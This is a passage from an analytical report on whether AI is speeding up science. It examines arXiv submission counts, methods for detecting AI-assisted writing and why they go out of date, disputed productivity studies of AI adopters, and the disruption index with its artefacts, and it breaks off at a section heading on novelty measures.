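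The count rose anyway, to a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays. The rise is not very surprising, because an author would need 17 papers in eight months to average more than two a month, and in the data of Nee and colleagues fewer than one mathematics author in 200 had even ten. Coauthors can also take turns submitting, as telescoper predicted.

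Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and use up much of the moderators' time. Contaldi found that prolific authors were not the main cause of the surge in mathematics. arXiv's database returned 39,267 papers for September 2026, within 3% of the official total, so almost all the papers in that total must have passed moderation. Rejected papers take up moderators' time but add little to the total, so both claims can be true. The cap may therefore save moderators a good deal of work while barely affecting the published count.

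Analysts looking for an acceleration should end the clean series at September 2026, as Contaldi did. For later months, they could limit the analysis to people who never submitted more than two papers a month before the cap, which changes little for them.

### What the papers contain

A count of papers is more informative when someone also checks their content. In June 2026, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) did this with three sets of arXiv data: records of essentially all papers from the past 20 years, titles and abstracts of about 380,000 papers from 2015 to 2025, and the full text of about 70,000 papers, drawn at random within selected categories for each year.

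Brand found little sign that total papers were accelerating outside the main AI category, which had more than quadrupled in recent years. Papers per active author rose smoothly, with no bend after ChatGPT. Because the mix of authors changes from year to year, Brand also looked at people who had posted on arXiv before 2020. Their output rose steeply under whole counting but was lower and nearly flat under fractional counting, so most of the apparent gain came from being named on papers with more coauthors. Authors new to arXiv each year, who might have been expected to use AI most, showed no real change.

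Papers did not contain more figures or tables, and theory papers did not contain more theorems and lemmas, either in total or per 10,000 words. This is also evidence against widespread splitting of papers up to 2025, because splitting would have lowered those numbers. The share of papers that link to computer code kept growing after ChatGPT's release, but no faster than before. Brand counted links by searching for the names of sites such as GitHub, which also picks up links to other people's code. The size of the linked code varied too much to show a trend.

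Brand measured similarity by turning each abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computing its distance from the average of the 25 closest abstracts of the previous month. Abstracts had been growing more alike for years. The only sudden change was in the language processing category, where abstracts converged as soon as ChatGPT appeared. Brand attributes this to a shift in topic, since more than 40% of the sampled computer science papers mentioned language models or something closely related.

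Brand also checked proofs for errors. He had AI agents extract theorems with their proofs, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 review 4,800 of them, and had the newer GPT-5.5 check a random subset. The reviewers did not have to catch every error, because if mathematicians were running their proofs past an AI before posting them, the errors that an AI can catch should have become rarer. Instead the error rate, if anything, rose in 2025, and some of the increase came from algebra mistakes that a model could easily have fixed. Brand suspects that many mathematicians were not using AI to check their work, though an influx of weaker papers would also have raised the error rate.

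The analysis covers only one server and none of the work that companies keep private. Figures and tables are weak stand-ins for results, and Brand did not trust AI models to judge whether a result was important. For the years up to 2025, though, Contaldi's figures for fields outside computer science support the analysis, and *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found few breaks in 2.5 million papers.

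The conclusion about paper counts is out of date for 2026. The second break came right at the end of Brand's yearly data, and single-author papers have since replaced larger teams as the most visible change in authorship. It is unclear whether the findings about what papers contain still hold. Repeating those measurements on mathematics papers from the summer of 2026 would be more useful than collecting another year of monthly totals. If theorems per paper and the error rate have stayed level while the number of papers doubled, mathematicians are posting twice as many theorems, and the next step is to find out whether those theorems matter. If theorems per paper have halved, mathematicians are spreading the same number of theorems over twice as many papers.

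### What a count can still show

Sudden differences between fields in paper counts are a reasonable sign of where AI has begun to change how people work, but a poor guide to how many people use it. A survey that Contaldi cites found that, by February 2026, economists and other social scientists were the most likely to use a popular AI coding agent and mathematicians the least likely, yet mathematics had by far the larger surge. The survey covered a single tool and came just before the surge, so mathematicians may have caught up or used something else. A few users in a field of pure reasoning may also be able to raise output more than many users in a field that has to collect data.

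Paper counts are best at measuring the workload of the people who check papers, because a worthless paper takes at least as much checking as a good one. Cutts says arXiv has about 300 volunteer moderators, which works out to about 135 posted papers each in September 2026, not counting rejected submissions. Boboris adds that the month's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Good papers can now wait days or weeks, according to Dietterich. Dahl expects the worst strain at small journals with part-time editors and hardly any staff, where submissions are growing fastest.

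## Comparing researchers who adopt AI with those who do not

Paper counts rise for many reasons, and comparing researchers with one another can rule out some of them. If researchers who use AI publish more than similar colleagues who don't, in the same field and the same months, then newcomers and general growth cannot explain the gap. But it is hard to tell who uses AI. Analysts usually infer it from the papers people post, so they have more evidence about researchers who post more papers.

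### How analysts detect AI use

Some studies look for papers that use AI as a research method, such as a neural network that sorts images of cells. Authors normally mention this in the abstract, so a program can learn to recognise it. Other studies look for papers written with help from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Authors often don't mention this help, so analysts have to look for signs of it in the wording.

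One way is to compare the words that people and machines use. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, took abstracts written before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite them. This told them how likely each word was to occur in a human sentence and in a rewritten one. From these figures they computed P(x), the probability of a whole sentence x if a person wrote it, and Q(x), its probability if the model did. They then looked for the share α (alpha) of machine-written sentences that best fits an abstract, which is the α that maximises

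the sum over all sentences x of log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

They counted a paper as AI-assisted if α was above 0.1. This is a low threshold, since a paper exceeds it if one sentence in eight clearly looks model-written and the other seven clearly look human (α = 1/8, or 0.125).

The excess-vocabulary method looks for words that have suddenly become more common than their earlier trend predicted, so it needs no machine-written text. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) used it in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. According to Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?*, they covered 14 million abstracts and found "delves" in 25 times as many 2024 abstracts as expected. To estimate how many authors use AI, analysts take the share of abstracts that contain at least one such marker word and subtract the share they would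 expect without AI. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) used one list of rare markers and one of common markers. From 2022 to 2024, the share of abstracts with a rare marker rose by 17.2 percentage points and the share with a common marker by 13.3 points, for an average estimate of 15.3%. The method can measure adoption in a field, but it cannot sort individual researchers into adopters and non-adopters, because people also use these words without AI.

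Other analysts train a neural network on labelled examples. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for mathematical text, wrongly flagged only 0.008% of proofs from 2018, 2019 and 2021. In August 2026 it flagged 17.6% of a sample of arXiv proofs. *MELD* (2026), a general detector, flagged 4.1% of arXiv text in 2023 and 25.4% in the first seven months of 2026. Wording changed much more in conclusions, discussions and related-work sections than in methods and results, which suggests authors used AI more to frame their work than to report it.

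Authors' own disclosures should produce few false positives, since hardly anyone would say they had used AI if they hadn't, but they miss much of the actual use. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) cites estimates that LLMs had modified text in up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024, and concludes that use has spread faster than disclosure. Authors also have reasons not to disclose. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS ran a commercial detector on all submissions to one of its tracks and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review. A rise in disclosures could therefore reflect greater use of AI or only greater willingness to disclose it.

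### Why detection goes out of date

"Delve" became a well-known sign of ChatGPT's style, and then it became a poor one. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives the share of abstracts in journals of the publisher MDPI that contain each of these words:

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| crucial | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
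| underscore | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| enhance | 3.2% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |

Bekkerman and colleagues found the same peak and fall for "delve" in the full texts of papers. Of the 14,484 words they tested, 796 surged after 2022 and 71 rose and then dropped. They attributed the drops to newer models and growing public awareness of AI style. Publicity probably played a part, since Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" began to fall on arXiv soon after people pointed it out in early 2024, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept rising.

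An analyst who kept using a list built around "delve" might therefore report that AI use fell in 2025. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) deals with this by using only fifteen words that the publicity did not seem to have affected. Analysts still need to replace such lists regularly. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), the words with the largest excess in 2026 include "reconfigured" and "foundational", which are not on the standard 2024 list.

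Trained detectors can also miss text from models they weren't trained on. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 LLM versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, then trained detectors, which wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the version they were checking caught nearly all the rewrites. Those trained only on a company's earlier models caught a median of about 95% for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% of rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

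Such a drop could make a time series misleading. Suppose 30% of authors use AI and a detector catches 99% of their abstracts, so it flags about 30% of all abstracts. If those authors all switch to a model whose text the detector catches only 3.8% of the time, it flags 2%, even though nobody has stopped using AI.

Adding more detectors helps only partly. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 side by side, the detectors caught nearly all the AI rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all versions kept false flags below 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram, the commercial detector that NeurIPS used, wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, before these two changes of model, so this problem affects their study less than it would affect a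 repeat in 2026.

### Writing with AI and the number of papers

Kusumegi and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, leaving out the core AI fields so that the boom in AI research would not inflate the results. They tracked 168,553 authors who had posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021. Each author's adoption date was the month of their first flagged paper.

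They then ran an event study, which compares output before and after that date. For comparison, they used authors with no flagged paper and assigned them random adoption dates. Their model allowed for each author's usual output and for anything that affected everyone in a particular month.

| | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per author in 2022 | 2.38 | 1.65 | 1.83 |
| Gain after adoption | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
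| Gain if only papers with α above 0.5 count as AI-assisted | 20.1% | 15.8% | 42.5% |
| Gain, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions | about 40% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Gain, authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

In a simpler linear model, the gain was 0.83 extra papers a year on arXiv, 0.66 on bioRxiv and 0.55 on SSRN. The results were similar when the researchers divided credit among coauthors, and the gain was positive in all 86 arXiv fields with at least 200 authors. The larger gains for authors in Asia fit the idea that AI helps mainly by making it easier to write in English. But names and workplaces are only rough guides to someone's first language.

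The study also tested whether good writing still indicates good research. It scored each abstract's complexity from the length of its sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a stand-in for quality. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, an AI conference.

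Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often hides weak research. Complexity in the AI-assisted group may instead mostly reflect how much of the text the model wrote, and researchers who leave the most writing to the model may also take the least care over their research. Under either explanation, knowledge would probably grow by less than the 36% increase in papers.

### Prolific authors who look like adopters

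Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argue that this design would show a gain even if AI had no effect. If a detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance that an author with n papers has at least one flagged is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If nobody used AI and the detector had a false-positive rate of 5% per paper, an author with two papers would have about a 10% chance of being flagged as an adopter at least once, and an author with ten papers would have about a 40% chance. The "adopters" would then be more productive on average than everyone else, only because authors with more papers have more chances to be flagged.

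The event study compares authors with their own past, which removes permanent differences in productivity, but its starting point is too low. The month before an author's first flagged paper cannot contain a flagged paper, and months without one tend to have fewer papers, so later output looks high by comparison. If papers arrive at random and a share p of them is flagged, average output in that month is 1 − p times its normal level, and the return to normal looks like a gain of p / (1 − p). Kusumegi and colleagues' detector flagged 14.7% of papers, which by this formula would produce a false gain of about 17%.

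Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose output did not depend on AI. A standard test found a significant gain in 99.8% of cases when they dated adoption by an author's first flagged paper, and in 4.9% when they assigned dates at random. They then repeated the event study on real arXiv data, where the average effect after adoption was 0.36 in logarithmic units, or about 43%. The effect was 0.37 when they treated every abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" as AI-assisted, 0.30 with random flags, and 0.11 when they ran the AI detector on papers from before ChatGPT. The 0.11 result suggests that their version of the detector wrongly flags several percent of human abstracts, so the 5% in the example is plausible.

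Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, that the distortion is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. Its size depends on how many papers get flagged, and the critics' random and keyword flags did not match the AI detector's rate. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues used random flags at the detector's rate, and several designs in which the low starting month cannot create a gain.

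| Test | Gain that remains |
|---|---|
| Original event study, arXiv | 36.2% |
| Excess over random flags at the same rate | about 13% |
| Authors flagged in 2023, output in early 2024 against early 2022 | 17.3% |
| Future adopters added to the comparison group | about 7%, a lower bound |

The comparison of 2022 with 2024 has no control group, so the result includes the effects of anything else that changed in those two years. However, the same calculation on data from before ChatGPT gave a change of −0.9%, which makes a general upward drift a less likely explanation. In another test, authors whose papers showed more signs of AI in one quarter posted more papers in the next, which did not happen before ChatGPT.

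The stricter threshold gives more support to the reply. It lowered the original estimate for arXiv from 36.2% to 20.1%, as the critics' formula predicts when fewer papers are flagged, but the excess over random flags rose from about 13% to about 20%. If the timing problem explained the whole result, there would have been no excess at either threshold.

The real association therefore seems likely to be perhaps 7% to 20%, roughly a fifth to a half of the original figure. The result for language needs the same correction. A group whose papers detectors flag more often will show a larger false gain, and *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) cites evidence that some detectors are biased against non-native English writers. This bias could explain part of the extra gain for authors in Asia.

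None of these tests shows that AI caused the remaining gain. A researcher with three finished projects to write up has more reason to try a chatbot than one with none, and would post more papers even without it. Ambitious people may also adopt new tools sooner. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that adoption is not random and make no causal claim.

### AI as a research method

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, studied the use of AI methods in research rather than the use of AI for writing. They covered 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. To find the papers that apply AI methods, they trained a language model on papers from AI journals and conferences, then ran it on each paper's title and abstract. It identified 310,957 papers,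 or 0.75% of the total.

The classifier had an F1 score of 0.875 when checked against experts' labels. This score combines precision (the share of papers it picked that really used AI) with recall (the share of AI papers it found), and 1 is perfect. AI papers are so rare that if the classifier wrongly picked 0.25% of all papers, those errors would make up a third of the papers it counted as AI. "AI" is also defined broadly here. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old, is among the most common methods.

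Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for others. The advantage in output and citations remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers. They take this as a sign that AI itself contributed, but say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

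Prolific authors could be a serious problem here too. In at least part of the study, anyone who had published one AI paper counted as an AI scientist. If 0.75% of papers got the AI label purely at random, an author with ten papers would have a 7% chance of qualifying and an author with 100 papers a 53% chance. When a random label is rare, authors who receive it have an average output 1 + v² times the overall mean, where v is the standard deviation of output divided by its mean. A v of 1.4 would be enough to produce a threefold gap even if AI had no effect on output, and scientific output is unequal enough to make that value plausible. Matching people on their early careers does not solve this, because the label also depends on how much they publish later.

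Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. They turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, sampled 1,000 papers at a time, and measured the distance from the average position to the farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for non-AI papers. It was shorter in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The most likely reason they found is that AI use concentrates in areas that already have plenty of data. Papers that cite the same AI paper also cite one another 22% less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper.

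This finding does not show that science as a whole has narrowed. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, so almost any set of papers chosen by method might look more compact than a general sample. Even if 0.75% of papers cluster together, the other 99.25% can still cover as wide a range of topics as before. The finding suggests instead that science could narrow if most research came to depend on methods that need large datasets. *When AI meets science* (Castro Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) also finds that AI-supported work is confined to very few topics, and reports much higher retraction rates for it in most fields. AI users may therefore be publishing more unreliable papers as well as more papers overall.

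### Why individual gains may not add up

Suppose ten adopters and ten non-adopters each publish ten papers a year. AI then lets each adopter finish first on two results that a non-adopter would otherwise have published. Adopters now publish twelve papers each and non-adopters eight. A comparison of the two groups shows a 50% advantage for AI users, but the field has produced as many results as before. The same can happen when people compete for journal space or grants.

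Even real gains can be hard to see in total output. If a fifth of authors each wrote 36% more papers, total output would rise by about 7%, close to a normal year's growth on arXiv. If the true gain is between 7% and 20%, total output would rise by only 1% to 4%, which could easily go unnoticed against the trend. The smaller estimates fit better with Contaldi's finding that growth outside computer science stayed near its usual pace until late 2025, and with Brand's finding that established authors' output, with credit divided among coauthors, was nearly flat.

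Comparing users with non-users can also understate how much AI speeds up research. If one laboratory uses AI to predict the structures of thousands of proteins and publishes them, biologists who don't use AI benefit too. Research could then speed up a great deal while the gap between users and non-users stayed small.

The comparison group is also disappearing. By 2026, many authors whose papers are never flagged will be heavily editing AI text or using a model that the detector misses. Future studies would do better to date adoption by something other than the papers, such as the day a university gives its staff access to an AI system. That would avoid the timing problem and the need for a detector, provided universities did not buy access just when their researchers were about to publish more anyway.

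## Citation and disruption measures

Researchers who use AI seem to post somewhat more papers than similar colleagues who don't, but paper counts don't measure whether anyone finds the work useful. Citations offer some evidence of this, because each one means another author chose to mention the work. Analysts use citations to measure how much attention a paper gets and whether it displaces the research it builds on.

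### Citation counts

Citations have grown faster than papers. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) report in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the median paper received 2 citations within five years in the 1980s and 9 by the 2000s. They call this citation inflation, because it happened as more papers were published and each cited more earlier work, not because research had become four times as useful. Total citations grow by about 5% a year, of which roughly 3 percentage points come from extra papers and 2 from longer reference lists. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020.

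To compare papers across fields and years, analysts normalise citation counts by dividing each paper's count by the average for its field and year. If mathematics papers from 2020 average 4 citations after three years, a paper with 12 citations scores 3. In a branch of biology where the average is 12, a paper needs 36 citations to score 3.

Normalising citation counts by field and year makes comparisons between papers fairer, but it also removes any sign of acceleration. The average score is set to 1 in every field and year, so it would stay at 1 even if every paper became twice as valuable. A normalised score can therefore show that one group of papers does better than another, but not that a whole field has sped up. For example, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared papers that use AI methods with papers that do not, using a sample of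 over a million. The AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth on creativity scores, which draw on both novelty and citations. Because this result ranks AI papers against other papers, it would look the same whether science was speeding up or slowing down.

Citations also accumulate too slowly to give early warning of an acceleration, though they might confirm one long afterwards. Other researchers have to read a paper, do their own work and publish it, and they sometimes overlook an important paper for years. Counts over a short window mostly favour fashionable topics and fields that publish quickly. Ding and colleagues used windows of three and ten years, and left out preprints, the fastest part of the public record, because databases often have incomplete citation data for them. For a paper posted in January 2026, around the time arXiv's growth jumped,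 a three-year count will be complete in early 2029 and a ten-year count in 2036.

### The disruption index

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index, or CD index, in 2017. If later authors cite a paper without citing the works it drew on, perhaps they no longer need those works. The index is

score = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

- F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its sources.
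- B is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its sources.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its sources but not the work itself.

Disruption scores run from −1 to 1, and analysts usually count citations over five years. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, who used established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a low score does not mean a work was unimportant.

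Suppose 10 later papers cite a paper but none of its sources, 5 cite both, and 35 cite only its sources. The paper's disruption score is (10 − 5) / (10 + 5 + 35) = 0.1. If the paper had a longer reference list, so that 85 later papers cited only its sources, the score would halve to 5/100, or 0.05, even though the paper would contain the same discovery and the same 15 papers would cite it.

Rearranging the formula shows why:

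score = [(F − B) / (F + B)] / [1 + R / (F + B)]

The top part is 1/3 in both cases and can never exceed 1. The bottom part has no upper limit, and Petersen and colleagues show that it grows in step with the average length of reference lists. Citing a single popular source can be enough to bring the score close to zero. If the paper in the example also cited a standard method that 1,000 other papers go on to cite, its score would fall to about 0.005.

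Longer lists also make it more likely that a later paper shares a source with the work by chance. If two of the ten papers that cited only the work also cite one of the added sources, F falls to 8, B rises to 7, and the score drops from 0.05 to 0.01. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) measured both effects in 47 million papers. The average score falls steeply as reference lists lengthen, turns negative at about 11 references, reaches its lowest point near 30 and then stays close to zero. They found the same pattern in randomly shuffled citation networks, where no paper is disruptive.

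### The dispute over falling disruption

The index became well known through Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They scored 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010, then repeated the analysis on four other collections with 20 million papers. The average score for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Between 1980 and 2010, the average patent score fell from 0.30 to 0.06 in computing and communications and from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine. Most of the decline came early in each series. Park and colleagues linked the decline to researchers relying on a narrower range of earlier work.

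Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant. Average disruptiveness fell because the amount of ordinary work grew. If AI leads to many more papers that add little, the average would fall further even if the number of breakthroughs was rising. Counting highly disruptive works each year would be a better way to detect an acceleration, provided that the measure identifies those works correctly.

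Many works with a disruption score of 1 may have it only because their references are missing from the database. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that B and R are zero for a work with no recorded references, so its score is F / F, or exactly 1, as soon as one later paper cites it. The original study included about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of 1. A bug in the plotting software left them out of the charts of scores, but the averages still included them. Holst and colleagues checked 100 of these papers and 100 of these patents that had no references in the databases, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did list references. The databases missed references more often for older works. Excluding the works that scored 1 almost eliminated the decline for papers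 and substantially reduced it for patents.

In their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reanalysed the original data using their critics' statistical adjustment for works without references. Disruption scores still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They point out that the fall for papers is about the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They also criticise SciSciNet, the open database that Holst and colleagues used for much of their analysis. About a fifth of the items they could check were not research, and the sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had opened, 48 were also in Web of Science, the original study's main source, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

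*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to say that the artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where most of them work, says almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but that this does not show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says the decline remains large. *The Economist* reports that the critics also reconstructed the original Web of Science data and say their conclusion holds there, while Funk says they did so improperly.

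The two sides' estimates are closer than their press releases suggest. A decline of 0.082 is between a sixth and a quarter of the drops first reported for the social and physical sciences. Most of the original fall therefore seems to have come from works without references and from citing habits, both of which the adjusted model accounts for. By Park and colleagues' benchmark, one paper that wrongly scores 1 raises an average as much as ten Nobel-winning papers would, so even a few percent of bad records can obscure a real trend.

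Citation inflation may account for some of the remaining decline. Petersen and colleagues simulated growing citation networks that included no innovation. While reference lists grew at their real rate, the average score fell about as much as in the original study, but when the simulation froze the lists at 34 references, it rose slightly. They also compared two formats of the journal *PNAS*, which handled submissions to both in the same way. Articles in the longer, online-only format had 39% more references and scores slightly closer to zero, and the difference in references explained the whole difference in scores.

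They then re-estimated the trend on 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, allowing for reference lists, citations and team size. Disruption rose by 0.06 standard deviations after about 2005, an increase they describe as noise. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, object that this period begins after the steepest decline, and that dropping articles with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations may remove the most disruptive work. The reference cutoff would exclude Watson and Crick's paper, which has six references. Both findings could be right, since there could have been a real decline before 1995 and a nearly flat trend afterwards.

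Bentley, Valverde and colleagues (2023), in *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?*, point out a further problem with averaging disruption scores, which is that a paper with two citations and a score of −1 cancels out a paper with 1,000 citations and a score of 1. When they gave more weight to heavily cited work and allowed for the growth of the literature, they found that disruption rose from the early 1990s to 2013. The direction of the trend can therefore depend on how analysts weight the papers.

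Wu and colleagues, who include the original study's three authors, list 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. Many of these studies apply versions of the same index to overlapping databases, so they share the same biases and are not fully independent evidence. Studies that don't use citations avoid those biases, but some of them are about car models or Japanese woodblock prints rather than research. The list includes one study in which AI papers became more disruptive after 2014 and another in which AI patents became less disruptive over two decades.

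### What AI-assisted writing does to the scores

All of this happened before researchers began using language models to help choose references. A model can find and format twenty extra references in a minute, which removes much of the effort that kept lists short. There is better evidence on what AI users cite than on how much they cite. Kusumegi and colleagues compared authors before and after they apparently adopted AI. Adopters cited works that were about four and a half months newer and had 2.3% lower citation impact, and they were 11.9% more likely to cite books.

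This may be good for research, since people are finding work they would have missed. But it changes the disruption index in ways unrelated to discovery. The table shows some illustrative changes to the earlier example.

| What changes | F | B | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 35 | 0.10 |
| The work has a longer reference list | 10 | 5 | 85 | 0.05 |
| Two later authors replace a familiar source with a less known one | 12 | 3 | 35 | 0.18 |
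| The work has some invented references in place of real ones | 11 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |
| All its references are invented | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Twice as many later papers, with the same habits | 20 | 10 | 70 | 0.10 |

More varied references make earlier papers look more disruptive, because later papers that cite them are less likely to cite their sources too. AI could also lower a paper's disruption score if a model follows the paper's reference list and suggests those sources as well, since more later papers would then cite both the paper and its sources. Which effect is larger probably depends on the tool.

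Language models sometimes invent references to plausible papers that do not exist, which recreates the problem that Holst and colleagues found in old records. A database that cannot match a reference to a real work usually drops it, and the shorter reference list tends to raise the citing paper's disruption score. If all of a paper's references are invented and dropped, it gets the maximum score once anyone cites it. If the database instead matches an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title, that paper gains a false citation. The errors in the old records created a false decline in disruption because they became rarer over time. If invented references become more common, they would create a false rise, which an analyst could easily mistake for an acceleration.

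Extra papers don't change the disruption index if they cite in the same way as earlier papers, as the last row shows, but they do raise raw citation counts. Because mathematicians posted so many more papers in 2026, a mathematics paper from 2024 will probably collect more citations than an equally good one from 2018. Normalising by field and year removes most of that advantage, because other papers from 2024 benefit too. It does not stop people from using easily produced papers to cite themselves or their friends.

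In December 2026, the newest papers with a nearly complete five-year window date from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the index has no full scores yet for research done with chatbots. But most of the papers that now determine a 2021 paper's score appeared after ChatGPT, and some of their authors used AI to pick references. Unusually high or low scores for 2021 may therefore reflect how people cited in 2025 rather than what researchers discovered in 2021.

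### Corrections and their limits

Excluding works with no recorded references is the simplest correction, and it removes the worst errors, but it also removes some real breakthroughs. Park and colleagues point out that Dennis Gabor's paper introducing holography and Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen's paper on quantum entanglement cited nothing. The exclusion also doesn't help when a database has lost only half of a work's references, or when an AI model has invented half of them. Analysts could measure how common invented references are by checking a sample of references each month and reporting the share that match no real work.

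Huang and Xie hold the number of references constant instead. In one method, they delete references at random until the groups they want to compare have lists of similar lengths, then recalculate the scores. This reversed a well-known finding that small teams are more disruptive than large ones, which suggests that list length had strongly distorted it. Their other method scores a work against one source at a time and averages the results. Suppose the work in the example has two sources. Against the first, F, B and R are 12, 3 and 15, for a score of 0.3. Against the second, they are 13, 2 and 25, for a score of 0.275. The average is about 0.29. Adding a third source with similar numbers would barely change it, whereas the ordinary index would fall. The average still varies somewhat with the number of references and depends on which sources authors choose.

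Randomised citation networks provide a baseline for the index values expected by chance. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes one method, which takes all citations from papers of one year to papers of another, shuffles the cited papers, and repeats this for every pair of years. Each paper keeps its number of references and citations, but the links between papers become random.

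Analysts disagree about how to use this baseline. After shuffling, hardly any later paper cites both a work and its sources, so the example's counts of 10, 5 and 35 become roughly 15, 0 and 35, and the random score is 0.3. The longer reference list halves both the real score, from 0.1 to 0.05, and the random score, from 0.3 to 0.15. The gap between them narrows from 0.2 to 0.1, but the real score remains a third of the random one. Holst and colleagues stress that random networks reproduce the decline. Park and colleagues reply that shuffling leaves R almost unchanged, so the two averages are bound to move together. They prefer to compare the networks using a version of the index that omits R, which still falls in the real data and stays flat in the random data. But this version is close to 1 in any shuffled network, so its flatness there is weak evidence about whether citing habits caused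 the real decline.

Petersen and colleagues argue in a companion paper, *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), that a fixed citation window does not remove citation inflation. The window limits how long citations accumulate, but not how many references each new paper contains.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026) argue in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that the index records changes in whom people cite, which can have many causes. None of these corrections addresses that objection. If three later papers enter a paper's calculation, and two cite it without its sources while one cites it with them, the paper scores 0.33. In data from a recent study of ageing scientists, Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in small research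 systems may cite local work instead of internationally known sources. AI tools that change whom authors cite could also move the index.

Huang and Xie tested their one-source-at-a-time score on six sets of work experts had recognised as breakthroughs, including Nobel-winning papers. It separated those papers from ordinary ones more sharply and consistently than the standard index. The score therefore captures something experts value, at least in papers whose references people chose themselves. Nobody can repeat the test on papers from 2026 until experts have had years to decide which were breakthroughs.

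## Measures of novelty and topic diversity in text

Novelty measures use a paper's text and reference list to score how unusual it is compared with earlier work. Analysts can examine this material on the day the paper appears, whereas they have to wait years for the citations needed for a disruption score. Common novelty measures are based on which sources a paper combines, which terms it introduces, or how much its text differs from earlier texts. If research sped up, more new ideas would appear each year, and these scores might show the change long before citations could. But AI now helps many authors with both wording and references, which could change the scores even if the ideas were no more novel.

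### Unusual combinations of journals

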